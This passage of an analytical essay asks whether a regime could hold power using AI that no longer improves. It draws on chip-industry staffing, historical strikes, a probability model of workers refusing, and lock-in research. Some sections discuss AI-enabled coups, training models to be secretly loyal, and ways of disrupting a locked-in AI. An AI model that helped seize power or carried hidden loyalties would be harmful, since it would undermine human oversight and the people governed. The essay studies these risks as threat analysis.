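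Some of these researchers would still be needed after a freeze. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, central teams develop new processes, while research teams in the factories improve the yield (the share of chips that work), stability and efficiency of existing ones. TSMC expects its main future projects to take about 89 per cent of its research budget in 2026. If the same share of researchers could leave, the workforce would shrink by 8,800 to 17,600 people. The reduction may be smaller, because one of those projects is a process already in production.

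ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025 and had over 44,000 employees, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The table applies the same assumptions about pay to ASML and assumes that all its researchers could leave. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* lists 53,000 employees at Micron and 42,000 at Nvidia. The table uses TSMC's percentages for Micron. Nvidia has no chip factories, so the table assumes that a regime copying an old chip could do without 80 to 90 per cent of Nvidia's staff.

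| Company | Staff | Staff a halt might save | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 90,600 | 8,800–17,600 | 10–19% |
| ASML | 44,000 | 6,900–13,800 | 16–31% |
| Micron | 53,000 | 5,200–10,300 | 10–19% |
| Nvidia | 42,000 | 33,600–37,800 | 80–90% |
| **Total** | **229,600** | **54,500–79,500** | **24–35%** |

About half of the saving or more comes from Nvidia. A halt would cut staff at the other three companies by only 11 to 22 per cent, because most people there make products, sell them or keep them working. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. A factory that kept making the same chips could skip the upgrades, but it would still need the servicing.

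### Why a small order still needs many specialists

These companies supply the whole world, whereas the regime in the earlier example needs only about 1,700 new chips a year. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 very large chips. If half of them work, 57 wafers a year would be enough, while TSMC's four biggest factory sites can process more than 13 million wafers a year.

The workforce wouldn't shrink in proportion to output. The 57 wafers have to go through the same kinds of machine as the 13 million, and somebody has to know how to run and repair each kind. If a small production line had 100 kinds of machine, and each kind needed one specialist on duty at all times, the line would need about 500 people, five for each kind to cover every shift. It would also need a memory factory, a packaging plant, and companies that make spare parts. ASML, which makes lithography machines, has 5,100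 suppliers on its own.

A regime could make this easier by copying an older chip. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, uses TSMC's 7-nanometre process, which doesn't depend on ASML's most complicated machines. TSMC's comparison implies that a circuit made on that process takes up about 1.8 times as much area and uses about 2.3 times as much power as the same circuit made on the 3-nanometre process. The regime would need more electricity and cooling, but it could buy simpler lithography machines and might find more people able to maintain them.

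Chipmakers commonly keep making old designs for years. TSMC's biggest sites still offer a process that is more than 20 years old. But TSMC has never stopped using that process, and its suppliers are still in business.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A chip factory can have the right machines and instructions and still produce mostly scrap. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and each one spoils 0.1 per cent of the chips. Only 37 per cent will work. If the loss at each step falls to 0.01 per cent, 90 per cent will work. Engineers achieve this by noticing, for example, that one machine runs slightly hot after cleaning, or that one supplier's chemical leaves more residue.

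They record some of what they learn. TSMC's employees registered 154,596 trade secrets in 2025, and the company gives awards for the best. But written knowledge doesn't seem to be enough. At one of ASML's training centres, an average of 400 employees a day practise on the same machines customers use, according to ASML's head of media relations. TSMC is also running short of experienced people to start up its new factories. TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* cites a report that the company has already called on almost all the Taiwanese teams it can spare.

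In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine.

Cotra gives two reasons why AI might cope better. Companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating the Taiwanese engineers' work would be profitable. AI may also become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

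A freeze makes both of these harder. A model whose weights no longer change can't learn an engineer's skill through further training, so somebody would have to teach it that skill before the freeze. It could keep notes on its own experiments and read them before the next attempt, but how fast it learned would depend on how capable it already was. A regime that froze its AI now would have to do without the gains in intelligence that Cotra's forecast assumes.

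Trial and error is also slow when a wafer takes three months to make. An AI that had to wait for finished chips before each change would get about four attempts a year. It could learn faster by testing wafers partway through production and running many experiments at once, but some faults appear only when the chip is complete.

But Lee's scenario is harsher than anything a regime is likely to face. Some engineers would probably stay, and others might come back for money or under threat. New staff, or an AI system, could learn far faster from a few people who know how a machine behaves than from a textbook.

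### What AI already does in chip factories

Chipmakers are already doing some of what Cotra describes. TSMC uses machine learning to investigate low yields, control its processes, detect failing equipment and inspect wafers for defects. It also estimates some measurements from a machine's sensor data instead of measuring every wafer. AI helps schedule which wafers go to which machine next, and the company uses AI tools on its registered trade secrets. ASML's support engineers use AI to diagnose machines so they can do maintenance before something breaks.

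TSMC hasn't needed fewer engineers as a result. In 2025, the number of professionals rose by 10 per cent and technicians by 2 per cent, while revenue in dollars rose by 36 per cent. This fits Lee's guess that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix problems. But TSMC was also building new factories, and its professionals include researchers, so we can't tell from these figures how many people a factory needs if it makes the same chips every year.

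AI is useful in design too. TSMC's recommended design methods include machine learning to help engineers create and check circuits faster. In *Message from our CFO*, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the company uses AI to bring new products to market sooner.

This would help a regime that develops better chips but do little for one that only copies existing chips. As with research on models, AI may replace chip designers long before robots can replace the people who repair lithography machines. A freeze would then reduce staffing by far less than the table suggests.

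### When toolmakers left Chinese factories

On 7 October 2022, the US Department of Commerce announced new export controls that restricted equipment sales to China's chip industry and required Americans to get permission before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips (Winston & Strawn, *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022).

One of the companies affected was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of flash memory, which stores files in phones and computers. The following week, Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing their employees from YMTC or preparing to. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that toolmakers had stopped selling YMTC equipment for making memory with 128 or more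 layers of storage cells, and had stopped supporting the machines it already had for this.

YMTC also let several of its own core employees with US citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022). Some of them had reportedly been important to its technical breakthroughs, as Benzinga's *Chinese Top Chipmaker Retaliates by Firing US Employees in Core Tech* notes. ASML told its American staff to stop serving any customers in China while it assessed the rules.

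YMTC kept making memory chips. In 2023, the analysis firm TechInsights found one of its 232-layer chips in a consumer drive, and by 2025 YMTC was selling chips with about 270 layers. The company hasn't published how far its output fell or how long it took to recover, but the case suggests that a factory can survive the sudden loss of foreign specialists if it keeps most of its own workforce.

The YMTC case is weaker evidence about a regime whose own engineers refuse to work, because YMTC still had thousands of employees who used the machines every day and could turn to Chinese toolmakers for some replacements. The controls also cut off new equipment and outside help, so it is hard to tell how much damage the departures alone did.

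Other factories kept their support because the US government allowed it. Intel received a one-year authorisation to continue making memory in Dalian, China, according to S&P Global. In 2025, the United States withdrew standing approvals that let Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their Chinese factories, then granted yearly licences for 2026. A regime with imported machines could therefore lose spare parts and servicing even if all its factory workers were loyal.

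### How the United States lost the recipe for Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads in 2000. By then, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO. The staff had kept few records, and the nuclear weapons agency had dismantled the factory except for a small pilot plant.

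The agency knew this was risky. It planned to practise in the pilot plant before opening a new factory in March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. But the factory opened about a year late, and the agency interrupted the pilot work to pay for other programmes. In March 2007, it found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The extra costs came to $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute material.

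According to a popular account by Historic Mysteries, the cause was that modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity from the ingredients, and the original material had needed it. The workers in the 1980s hadn't known it mattered, so even perfect records of what they did might not have been enough. An AI system trained on those records could have made the same mistake.

GAO blames much of the warhead's delay on poor management, since the new factory opened late by almost the same length of time. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further, arguing that the agency only needed to give the work more emphasis. If that is right, lost knowledge is less of an obstacle than it first appears. But the agency had money, a pilot plant, national laboratories and several years to experiment. It had earlier dropped plans for a substitute because it was confident it could make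 Fogbank again. Its own review of a previous warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

The agency had more success with salvage on another weapon, the B61 bomb. It couldn't make a satisfactory substitute for a material it no longer produced, so it took the original material out of bombs it was dismantling, much as a technician might take parts from a broken server. This worked partly because the government had cut the number of bombs that needed refurbishing by about two thirds.

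A regime would face a similar choice with its chips. If it used only its existing stock for ten years and then tried to start production, it might have long-idle factories and few people who remembered how to run them. It could preserve the skill by running a small production line throughout the freeze, but then it would depend on several hundred specialists and their suppliers from the first day.

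## Does a smaller workforce mean a weaker check?

A smaller crew doesn't necessarily have less power over a regime. Engineers' power depends less on their number than on what share of the qualified people the regime needs, how quickly it can replace them, and whether they act together. In 1974, about 450 workers at one power station were crucial to a strike that brought down the government of Northern Ireland. In 1981, by contrast, the United States kept its airliners flying after dismissing more than 11,000 air traffic controllers.

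### A simple model of refusal

Suppose that *N* people can do some kind of work, a regime needs at least *m* of them, and each one complies with probability *p*. The required share is *m*/*N*. If everyone decides independently, the regime's chance of finding its minimum crew is

P(at least *m* comply) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*), for *k* from *m* to *N*

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *N*. The formula adds the chance that exactly *m* people comply to the chance that exactly *m* + 1 do, and so on up to all *N*.

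For example, suppose 500 people can operate a regime's AI, the regime needs 100 of them, and each has a 30 per cent chance of complying. On average 150 will comply, and the chance of getting fewer than 100 is less than one in a million. Now suppose 5,000 people can do the research for a better model, the regime needs 3,000 of them, and each has the same 30 per cent chance of complying. Only about 1,500 will comply, so the regime has practically no chance of getting enough people.

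This regime can run its AI but can't improve it, as the argument for a freeze predicts. The reason is the share of each workforce it needs, not the small size of the operating crew. The regime would almost certainly fail if it needed 300 of the 500 operators, and almost certainly succeed if it needed only 1,000 of the 5,000 researchers. In large groups of people who decide independently, it succeeds if the required share is clearly below *p* and fails if the share is clearly above. Headcount matters mostly in very small groups, where chance has more effect on the result. A regime that needs four people out of ten has a 35 per cent chance of getting them, while one that needs 400 out of 1,000 has almost no chance.

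Colleagues rarely decide independently, though, because they talk to each other, belong to the same unions and watch what others do. If everyone makes a single joint decision, the regime's chance is 30 per cent in both cases. The table also shows what happens if people decide in five equal teams, each with a 30 per cent chance of complying.

| How people decide | Regime needs 100 of 500 | Regime needs 3,000 of 5,000 |
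|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | Almost certain to succeed | Practically impossible |
| In five equal teams | 83% | 16% |
| All together | 30% | 30% |

Acting together gives the operators much more power, because the regime could otherwise pick out the few people it needs. It adds less to the researchers' power, because their separate refusals would already have been enough to stop the work. Organisation therefore matters more under a freeze. If a regime needs only a fifth of its engineers, a union or a joint pledge may decide whether their refusal has any effect.

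Small crews may find it easier to organise. Forty people who share a building can agree on a plan over lunch, while 5,000 researchers in several cities need elected leaders or a public letter. But the regime can watch 40 people more closely, and one informer might be enough to expose their plan.

### Who can do the work

The model treats workers as interchangeable, which makes a regime's task look too easy. Suppose the regime needs ten people out of 50, or 20 per cent. If any ten will do, it has a 96 per cent chance of finding them at *p* = 0.3. But suppose the 50 consist of five people in each of ten trades, such as electricians and network engineers, and the regime still needs ten people but must have one from each trade. It has an 83 per cent chance of filling any one post, but only a 16 per cent chance of filling all ten.

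A regime can improve its chances by increasing *N*, the number of people who could do the work. This is easier when the skills are common. A city, for example, has many electricians who have never worked in a data centre but could learn the job. The regime can also hire foreigners, call back retired staff or have AI direct unskilled people through earpieces. If AI direction let 5,000 soldiers do work that only 500 technicians could do before, the regime would need 2 per cent of the soldiers to fill 100 posts. It could succeed even if all the original technicians refused together.

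Secret passwords and knowledge of a particular site reduce *N*. If only one administrator knows the password for the system that stores the weights, that person is the whole workforce for one essential task. A regime would want several people to have the password, but a company that feared a takeover could require two of three people to approve any access to the weights. If each had a 30 per cent chance of complying, the regime would have a 22 per cent chance of getting in, compared with 66 per cent if one approval were enough.

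*N* also grows as a regime trains new people, so it matters how long the regime can wait. A walkout by operators could hurt it within days, while one by researchers might not hurt it for years. Operators can therefore have more power than researchers in the first week of a strike, even if they are easier to train.

### Pay, threats, slow work and sabotage

A regime can also try to raise *p*. Headcount matters more here, because bribes and guards cost more when there are more people. Paying 100 operators $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, compared with $3 billion for 3,000 researchers. Threats can also raise *p*. If they raised the chance of compliance from 30 to 70 per cent, about 3,500 of the 5,000 researchers would comply, which would be enough for the regime.

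Coerced people can do creative work. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed the Tu-2 bomber as a prisoner, in a design bureau that the secret police had staffed with arrested engineers. His jailers could see whether the bomber flew. It would be harder to tell whether a captive AI researcher was holding back, because most experiments fail even when researchers do their best, and nobody else can detect a good idea that a researcher never mentions.

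People who comply may still work slowly. During the Second World War, the American intelligence service's *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* advised workers in enemy territory to take their time and managers to refer decisions to committees. If each operator did half the normal work, the regime would need 200 operators instead of 100. Only about 150 would comply, so the regime would almost certainly fail. But slow work is easier to notice in operations than in research, because the regime can count the running servers and compare the model's answers with those it gave on the first day.

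Sabotage is a different risk, because it may take only one person. If each member of a crew has a 1 per cent chance of being a saboteur, the chance that the crew includes at least one is 63 per cent for a crew of 100 and about 10 per cent for a crew of ten. A small crew is safer in this respect, but each member probably has more access and fewer colleagues checking their work.

The worst sabotage might go unnoticed for years. Forethought warns that someone training an AI system could make it secretly loyal to themselves, and that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems. It worries mainly about company leaders doing this, but an unwilling engineer could use the same method against a regime. Each round of training would be another opportunity. A freeze would end those opportunities but preserve any hidden flaw already in the weights.

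### Power workers in Northern Ireland, 1974

In May 1974, the Ulster Workers' Council declared a general strike against Northern Ireland's new government, the Executive. Some unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, were sharing power in it with Irish nationalists. The strikers were loyalists, hard-line unionists who rejected sharing power. They were attacking an elected government with the help of armed groups, so the case shows that workers can use this kind of power against legitimate rulers too.

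The strike started badly. According to Anderson's *Fourteen May Days* (1994), an overwhelming majority of people went to work on the first morning, and the council had organised effectively only in the power stations. It planned to cut output from 725 megawatts to about 400. By lunchtime, supply was down to 60 per cent.

That was enough to stop many people who had wanted to work. Several large factories closed that morning for lack of power, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers Council strike*. Armed loyalists blocked roads and frightened workers out of other factories. Anderson argues that people whose factories had no power, or who left out of fear, were locked out rather than on strike. By the sixth day, electricity generation was at about a third of normal, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*.

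The authorities had plenty of people, but few who could run a power station. Britain had 16,500 troops in Northern Ireland, according to Time's *Northern Ireland*, but on the fourth day members of the Executive learned that the Army couldn't run the stations on its own. Two days later, a minister told the House of Commons that the British government might provide technicians through the Army, but only as support (Hansard, 1974).

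Managers and control engineers stayed at work and shared out the available electricity. On 21 May, commerce minister Hume (1974) thanked them in the regional assembly but warned that the system could collapse at any moment. Only two stations were still running, Coolkeeragh in the west and Ballylumford in the east, and Coolkeeragh depended on a single generating set with mechanical trouble.

About 40 per cent of Coolkeeragh's staff were still reporting for work. But Phoenix's *Debate raged on how to handle strikers*, drawing on the Executive's minutes, reports that Hume told his colleagues he had heard Ballylumford would shut down completely if these people worked. The simple model leaves out this kind of retaliation. The Executive had willing workers at one station but couldn't use them, because the strikers could do more damage at the other.

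On 27 May, the Army took over 21 petrol stations. According to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), it had technical problems at the refineries and moved less oil in the first few hours than the strikers' distribution scheme had. The strikers responded by announcing that Ballylumford would close at midnight. Time reports that a total blackout would have stopped the pumps at every water and sewage plant. The Executive collapsed the next day.

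In *Paisley* (1986), Moloney and Pollak write that winning over the Ballylumford workers was enough to ensure the strike's success. They put the workforce at 450 in 1977, when the station produced two thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity. Melaugh gives more weight to Protestants' deep sense of alienation and also blames the British government's chaotic response. Intimidation makes the workers' own power harder to judge, because loyalist armed groups controlled the approach to Ballylumford and could have reduced its output without the workers' agreement.

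A second strike three years later is better evidence that the crew mattered. Many of the same groups took part, led by the loyalist politician Ian Paisley, and demanded tougher action against the Irish Republican Army and a return to majority rule. This time the Ballylumford workers voted nearly three to two against joining, and electricity kept flowing. The strikers again blocked roads and threatened people, but fewer and fewer businesses closed, and the strike failed within two weeks.

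The government was better prepared in 1977 than it had been for the first strike three years earlier. It flew in 1,200 extra soldiers, and officials planned to use specialist troops if fuel tanker drivers refused to work, according to The Irish Times' *Determined planning to defeat Paisley*. Lynn and Melaugh record in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)* that the defence secretary still warned that the Army might be unable to maintain essential services. The minister in charge of Northern Ireland still needed the workers' goodwill, so he met a delegation from Ballylumford before the vote and signed a statement promising more police and longer prison sentences for terrorism.

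Modern power stations need far fewer people than older ones. If all 30 permanent staff of a gas plant like the new one in Georgia refused together, the AI campus it supplied might lose power unless it had another source or the regime already had replacements who knew the plant. A crew of 30 would be cheaper to bribe or guard than a crew of 450, but the plant would still need its crew just as much.

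### American air traffic controllers, 1981

In August 1981, more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for better pay and shorter hours. Federal employees had no right to strike, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed those who didn't return within two days. Fewer than a third of the country's 16,200 controllers remained.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, filled the gaps with supervisors and military controllers. The number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 before the strike to about 3,400 afterwards, according to McLure's testimony to Congress, *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (1986). The FAA cut traffic by only about 20 per cent and lifted the last special restrictions in December 1983.

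Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. Controllers had previously needed four to five years to qualify fully. The government halved that time by waiving some requirements, but about half of the recruits failed or dropped out. By September 1985, the FAA had about 8,300 fully qualified controllers. It had replaced only 57 of the 243 it had lost at the centre that handles high-altitude traffic around New York, and the controllers there worked 54,000 hours of overtime that year.

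Most controllers and managers still rated the system's safety as adequate or better in a survey by the government's auditors. But the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, reviewed the findings and concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) therefore recommended new limits on traffic until the FAA had enough qualified staff.

The problems lasted for years. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) found fewer controllers handling considerably more traffic than before the strike. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) reported that the agency was only 4 per cent short of its overall target, but that staffing at some sites still differed greatly from its standards. The FAA could have gained experienced people quickly by rehiring some of those it had dismissed, but GAO found that over 60 per cent of the remaining workforce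 and 85 per cent of managers at the largest sites opposed this.

The controllers lost partly because the FAA had other qualified people and could ration the service, cancelling some flights and keeping the rest far enough apart. The minimum crew wasn't fixed, because cutting traffic reduced the number of controllers the system needed. A regime could similarly cut surveillance or administration to suit a smaller crew, but rationing would help less if the regime lost everyone who could restart the cooling or restore the network.

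### Venezuela's oil company, 2002–03

The strike at Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), the state oil company, is closer to the situation a regime would fear, because technical staff and managers tried to remove a president. It began on 2 December 2002 and lasted about two months. PDVSA usually produced 2.5 to 3 million barrels a day. Inter Press Service reported that output fell to 25,000 barrels a day, about 1 per cent of normal, on the worst days of December. Former PDVSA officials gave a higher figure for production during the strike, 340,000 barrels a day, half of it from private licensees, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* (2003).

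President Hugo Chávez dismissed more than 18,000 PDVSA workers, close to half the company's workforce. Mares and Altamirano (2007), in *Venezuela's PDVSA and World Energy Markets*, report that those dismissed included 67 per cent of executives and 56 per cent of professionals. The finance department lost 87 per cent of its staff and the planning department 80 per cent.

Chávez found replacements in many places. PDVSA, the state oil company, called in retired employees, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles*. Hart Energy's *Venezuela fast tracks oil and people* reports that the company also used soldiers, students and people from nearby communities, and hired 5,000 new employees on probation. Production recovered faster than many analysts had expected. By March 2003, even striking workers and independent analysts put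 output at about 2 million barrels a day, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. By mid-year, PDVSA said output was back above 3 million.

The company's figures may have been too high. For 2004, the Venezuelan government reported production of 3.1 million barrels a day, but the International Energy Agency and the US Department of Energy put it at 2.6 million. Mares and Altamirano conclude that by 2007 PDVSA still couldn't operate as it had before the dismissals. They also find its combined oil and gas output in 2005 was about a fifth below its 1998 level. But output had started falling before the strike, so the dismissals can't explain all of the decline.

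Some of the work that suffered wasn't immediately needed to pump oil. In January 2005, the government missed a $35 million payment on debts linked to the oil price. It said it had the money but couldn't calculate the amount owed because PDVSA had dismissed so many people. In 2003, the company also stopped making Orimulsion, a power-station fuel that its own researchers had developed from very heavy oil. The government said its price was too low, while others thought PDVSA no longer had enough money and skilled people to make it.

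The stoppage also damaged equipment. PDVSA put its losses at $12.8 billion, according to BNamericas' *Minister*. The company accused strikers of sabotage, but some old wells would have suffered even without it, because they needed constant injections of water, steam or gas to keep producing. A data centre would probably be easier to restart, since chips still work after being switched off. A chip factory might be more like the old wells, because wafers can spoil partway through production.

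Chávez stayed in office until his death in 2013 despite PDVSA's weaker performance. Oil prices rose so much that the company's revenue reached a record in 2005, even with lower output and higher costs. The case supports the idea that a ruler can survive the loss of many specialists if he can accept worse service and slower development. But Chávez still had about half the workforce and many retired experts to draw on. If the retirees had also refused to work, production might have stayed close to its December level for much longer.

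### Twitter after the layoffs of 2022

Twitter is a closer match for AI in its technology, though not in its politics. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, when it had about 7,500 employees, and dismissed roughly half of them a week later. He then told the rest to commit to long, intense hours or leave with severance pay, and many left. In April 2023, he told the BBC that about 1,500 remained. He had brought in some engineers from Tesla, another of his companies, but nobody replaced most of those who had gone.

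The service kept running, with occasional failures, although many former employees had expected it to collapse. On 6 March 2023, for example, links and images stopped working for many users after an internal change went wrong. The newsletter Platformer reported that only one engineer had been assigned to the project that caused the failure. In July, the company temporarily limited how many posts people could read, which Musk blamed on other companies collecting Twitter's data.

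Twitter's closure of its Sacramento data centre shows how knowledge of a site can matter. At the end of 2022, Musk ordered staff to move the servers out quickly, against the advice of the company's infrastructure managers. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, Musk later called this a mistake and said nobody had told him that Twitter's software contained about 70,000 references to Sacramento. The move caused problems for about two months. A regime that didn't move its servers would avoid this kind of problem.

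Some parts of the service got worse. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that the company had cut the engineers who worked on user safety from 279 to 55. The company also took 20 per cent longer to respond to reports of hateful posts, and 75 per cent longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half, although many advertisers had left because of the company's policies rather than its engineering.

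Twitter also kept developing its service with about a fifth of its former workforce, adding longer posts, voice and video calls and other features. This weakens the assumption that maintaining a service takes few people while improving it takes many, though adding features to an app is much easier than training a better AI model.

The case is weak evidence of how many people a regime would need after a mass refusal. Musk chose many of those who left, and those who stayed had accepted his terms. Because the dismissals weren't a strike, nobody was trying to shut the service down. If 6,000 employees had instead planned to leave together, they might have included everyone who understood some essential system.

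### What gives AI company staff leverage

OpenAI's staff organised a threat of that kind in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and the number of signatures soon passed 700. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman was back and most of the board had gone.

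In the model's terms, the employees came close to making one joint decision, because they worked for a single company and could watch the number of signatures rise. Microsoft had also offered them jobs, so they stood to lose much less by refusing than the American controllers had lost. Many also had a financial reason to refuse, because they owned shares in OpenAI that would lose value if the company fell apart.

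The signatories' leverage came mainly from their work on better models. ChatGPT kept running throughout, since they had threatened to leave but hadn't stopped work. Investors valued OpenAI largely for what it might build next, and without its researchers it would have had little chance of staying ahead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had the rights and the ability to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft already ran the data centres and offered OpenAI's models to its own customers.

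A board that only wanted to keep the existing models running would have been in a stronger position, but still an insecure one. If everyone who signed had left, the company would have had fewer than 70 employees, and perhaps none who understood some parts of the serving software. It would also have depended on Microsoft's data-centre staff while Microsoft was hiring the company's engineers. This threat to operations probably mattered less to the outcome than the threat to future models.

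A staff protest in February 2026 put much less pressure on employers. The US military wanted to use AI models without the limits Anthropic insisted on, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to insist on the same limits. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included protections against both uses.

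The letter asked company leaders to stand together but didn't threaten a walkout. Even if all the signatories had left, Google would have lost well under 1 per cent of its workforce. Their departure could still have caused trouble if they made up most of an essential team, but the number of signatures doesn't show whether they did. Their strongest leverage was probably again over future models, because AI companies compete hard to hire and keep researchers.

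That leverage works better on an employer than on a government that has its own copy of a model and is satisfied with it. Only the people who run the government's servers could stop it from using that model.

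## Would AI that no longer improves be enough to hold power?

A regime could probably control its own population for some years with AI that no longer improved, if that AI could already replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. The regime would be much less safe from foreign states. At the recent pace of progress, models that anyone can download would match a leading model within about a year after it stopped improving, and the best models would be far ahead of it within three or four years.

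### Taking power and keeping it

A group that uses AI to take power may need an advantage only briefly. Suppose the head of an AI company has a model that can break into the army's communications faster than anyone can repair them. If the coup takes three weeks, the advantage only has to last that long, and it doesn't matter to the plotters if a rival company has an equally good model after that.

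A rival might well have one by then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, support this. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Google's best model tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while another Anthropic model and one from OpenAI shared first place.

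Once in office, the group also has the police, the treasury and the data centres, so it depends less on surprise. But it now needs AI that keeps working for years against people who have time to study it. A freeze would affect some of this work more than the rest. A model that checks tax returns works as well in its fifth year as in its first if the tax rules stay the same, but one that defends computer networks has to keep up with the attackers' models.

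### The case that a fixed system could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Past regimes changed when leaders died, supporters turned against them or foreigners invaded. AI systems don't age, and an institution can keep copies of them in many places, so no single fire or earthquake would destroy them all.

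Copies can also correct each other's errors. Suppose random hardware faults give each of three copies a 1 per cent chance of answering a question wrongly. If the institution accepts the majority's answer, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.001 per cent.

This protects the stored goals, but an AI system that learns on the job might start to interpret them differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to a well-tested state, starting fresh copies of the original for important decisions, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If the institution never improved its AI, the systems doing the testing would be at least as capable as the ones they tested, so a disloyal system would find it harder to fool them.

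The argument assumes much more than a regime could have today. Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Those tasks include producing energy and materials, so their institution already has machines that can do the work of the electricians, miners and chipmakers a present-day regime depends on. They also assume that AI can be made to reliably pursue the intended goals, and that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Even then, they say, the institution might have to keep its AI as advanced as any other or ban anything better.

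In their surveillance example, Finnveden and colleagues dedicate eight A100 GPUs to watching each person, which they think probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. Renting those chips in 2022 cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person a year. The regime in the earlier example could watch 1,250 people this way, one for each of its servers. Finnveden and colleagues expect computing to become much cheaper and think far less surveillance would probably be enough. A regime could also have each server read many people's messages in turn.

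### How the stability might fail

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the argument about copying but looks for ways to break the stability it predicts. One is to add random noise to a model's weights while it runs. This would change the model's answers and probably make it less capable, which might give opponents a chance to act. But Formation Research expects the effect to be brief, and a regime could reload a clean copy. Adding the noise would also require access to the running system, so it would probably depend on a disloyal operator.

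Another suggestion is to build in regular restarts or an expiry date, so that other people have a chance to act when the system stops. Finnveden and colleagues recommend resets for the opposite purpose, to restore the system's original goals. A regime with a thousand copies could restart ten at a time and always have AI running. An expiry date might work better, but developers would have to include it before the regime got the model, and the regime's engineers or its AI might be able to remove it. Formation Research limits its proposals to AI of roughly human ability and says some of them would fail against anything much more capable.

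A more serious weakness is that voting removes only errors that copies make independently. If every copy has the same weights, a message that fools one will probably fool them all, and a thousand votes will produce the same wrong answer as one. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving copies slightly different backgrounds, but that helps only if the differences affect the flaw. They admit they can't rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage if one institution holds most of the power.

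### When would rivals match a frozen leader?

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI also reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average 8 points behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. If a regime stopped improving the best closed model and everyone else kept up the same pace, open-weight models would match it in 8 ÷ 14 years, or about seven months. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which gives a range of six to just over nine months.

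Epoch's direct estimate of the delay is only four months, because it counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. Requiring a higher score raises the estimate to six months. Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The delay may be longer in practice, since *How far behind are open models* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

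The table assumes that the regime freezes the best closed model and that the gap between closed and open-weight models stays at 8 points.

| Time since the freeze | Best closed model compared with the frozen one | Best open-weight model compared with the frozen one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 points ahead | 1 point behind |
| 1 year | 14 points ahead | 6 points ahead |
| 2 years | 28 points ahead | 20 points ahead |
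| 3.5 years | 49 points ahead | 41 points ahead |
| 5 years | 70 points ahead | 62 points ahead |

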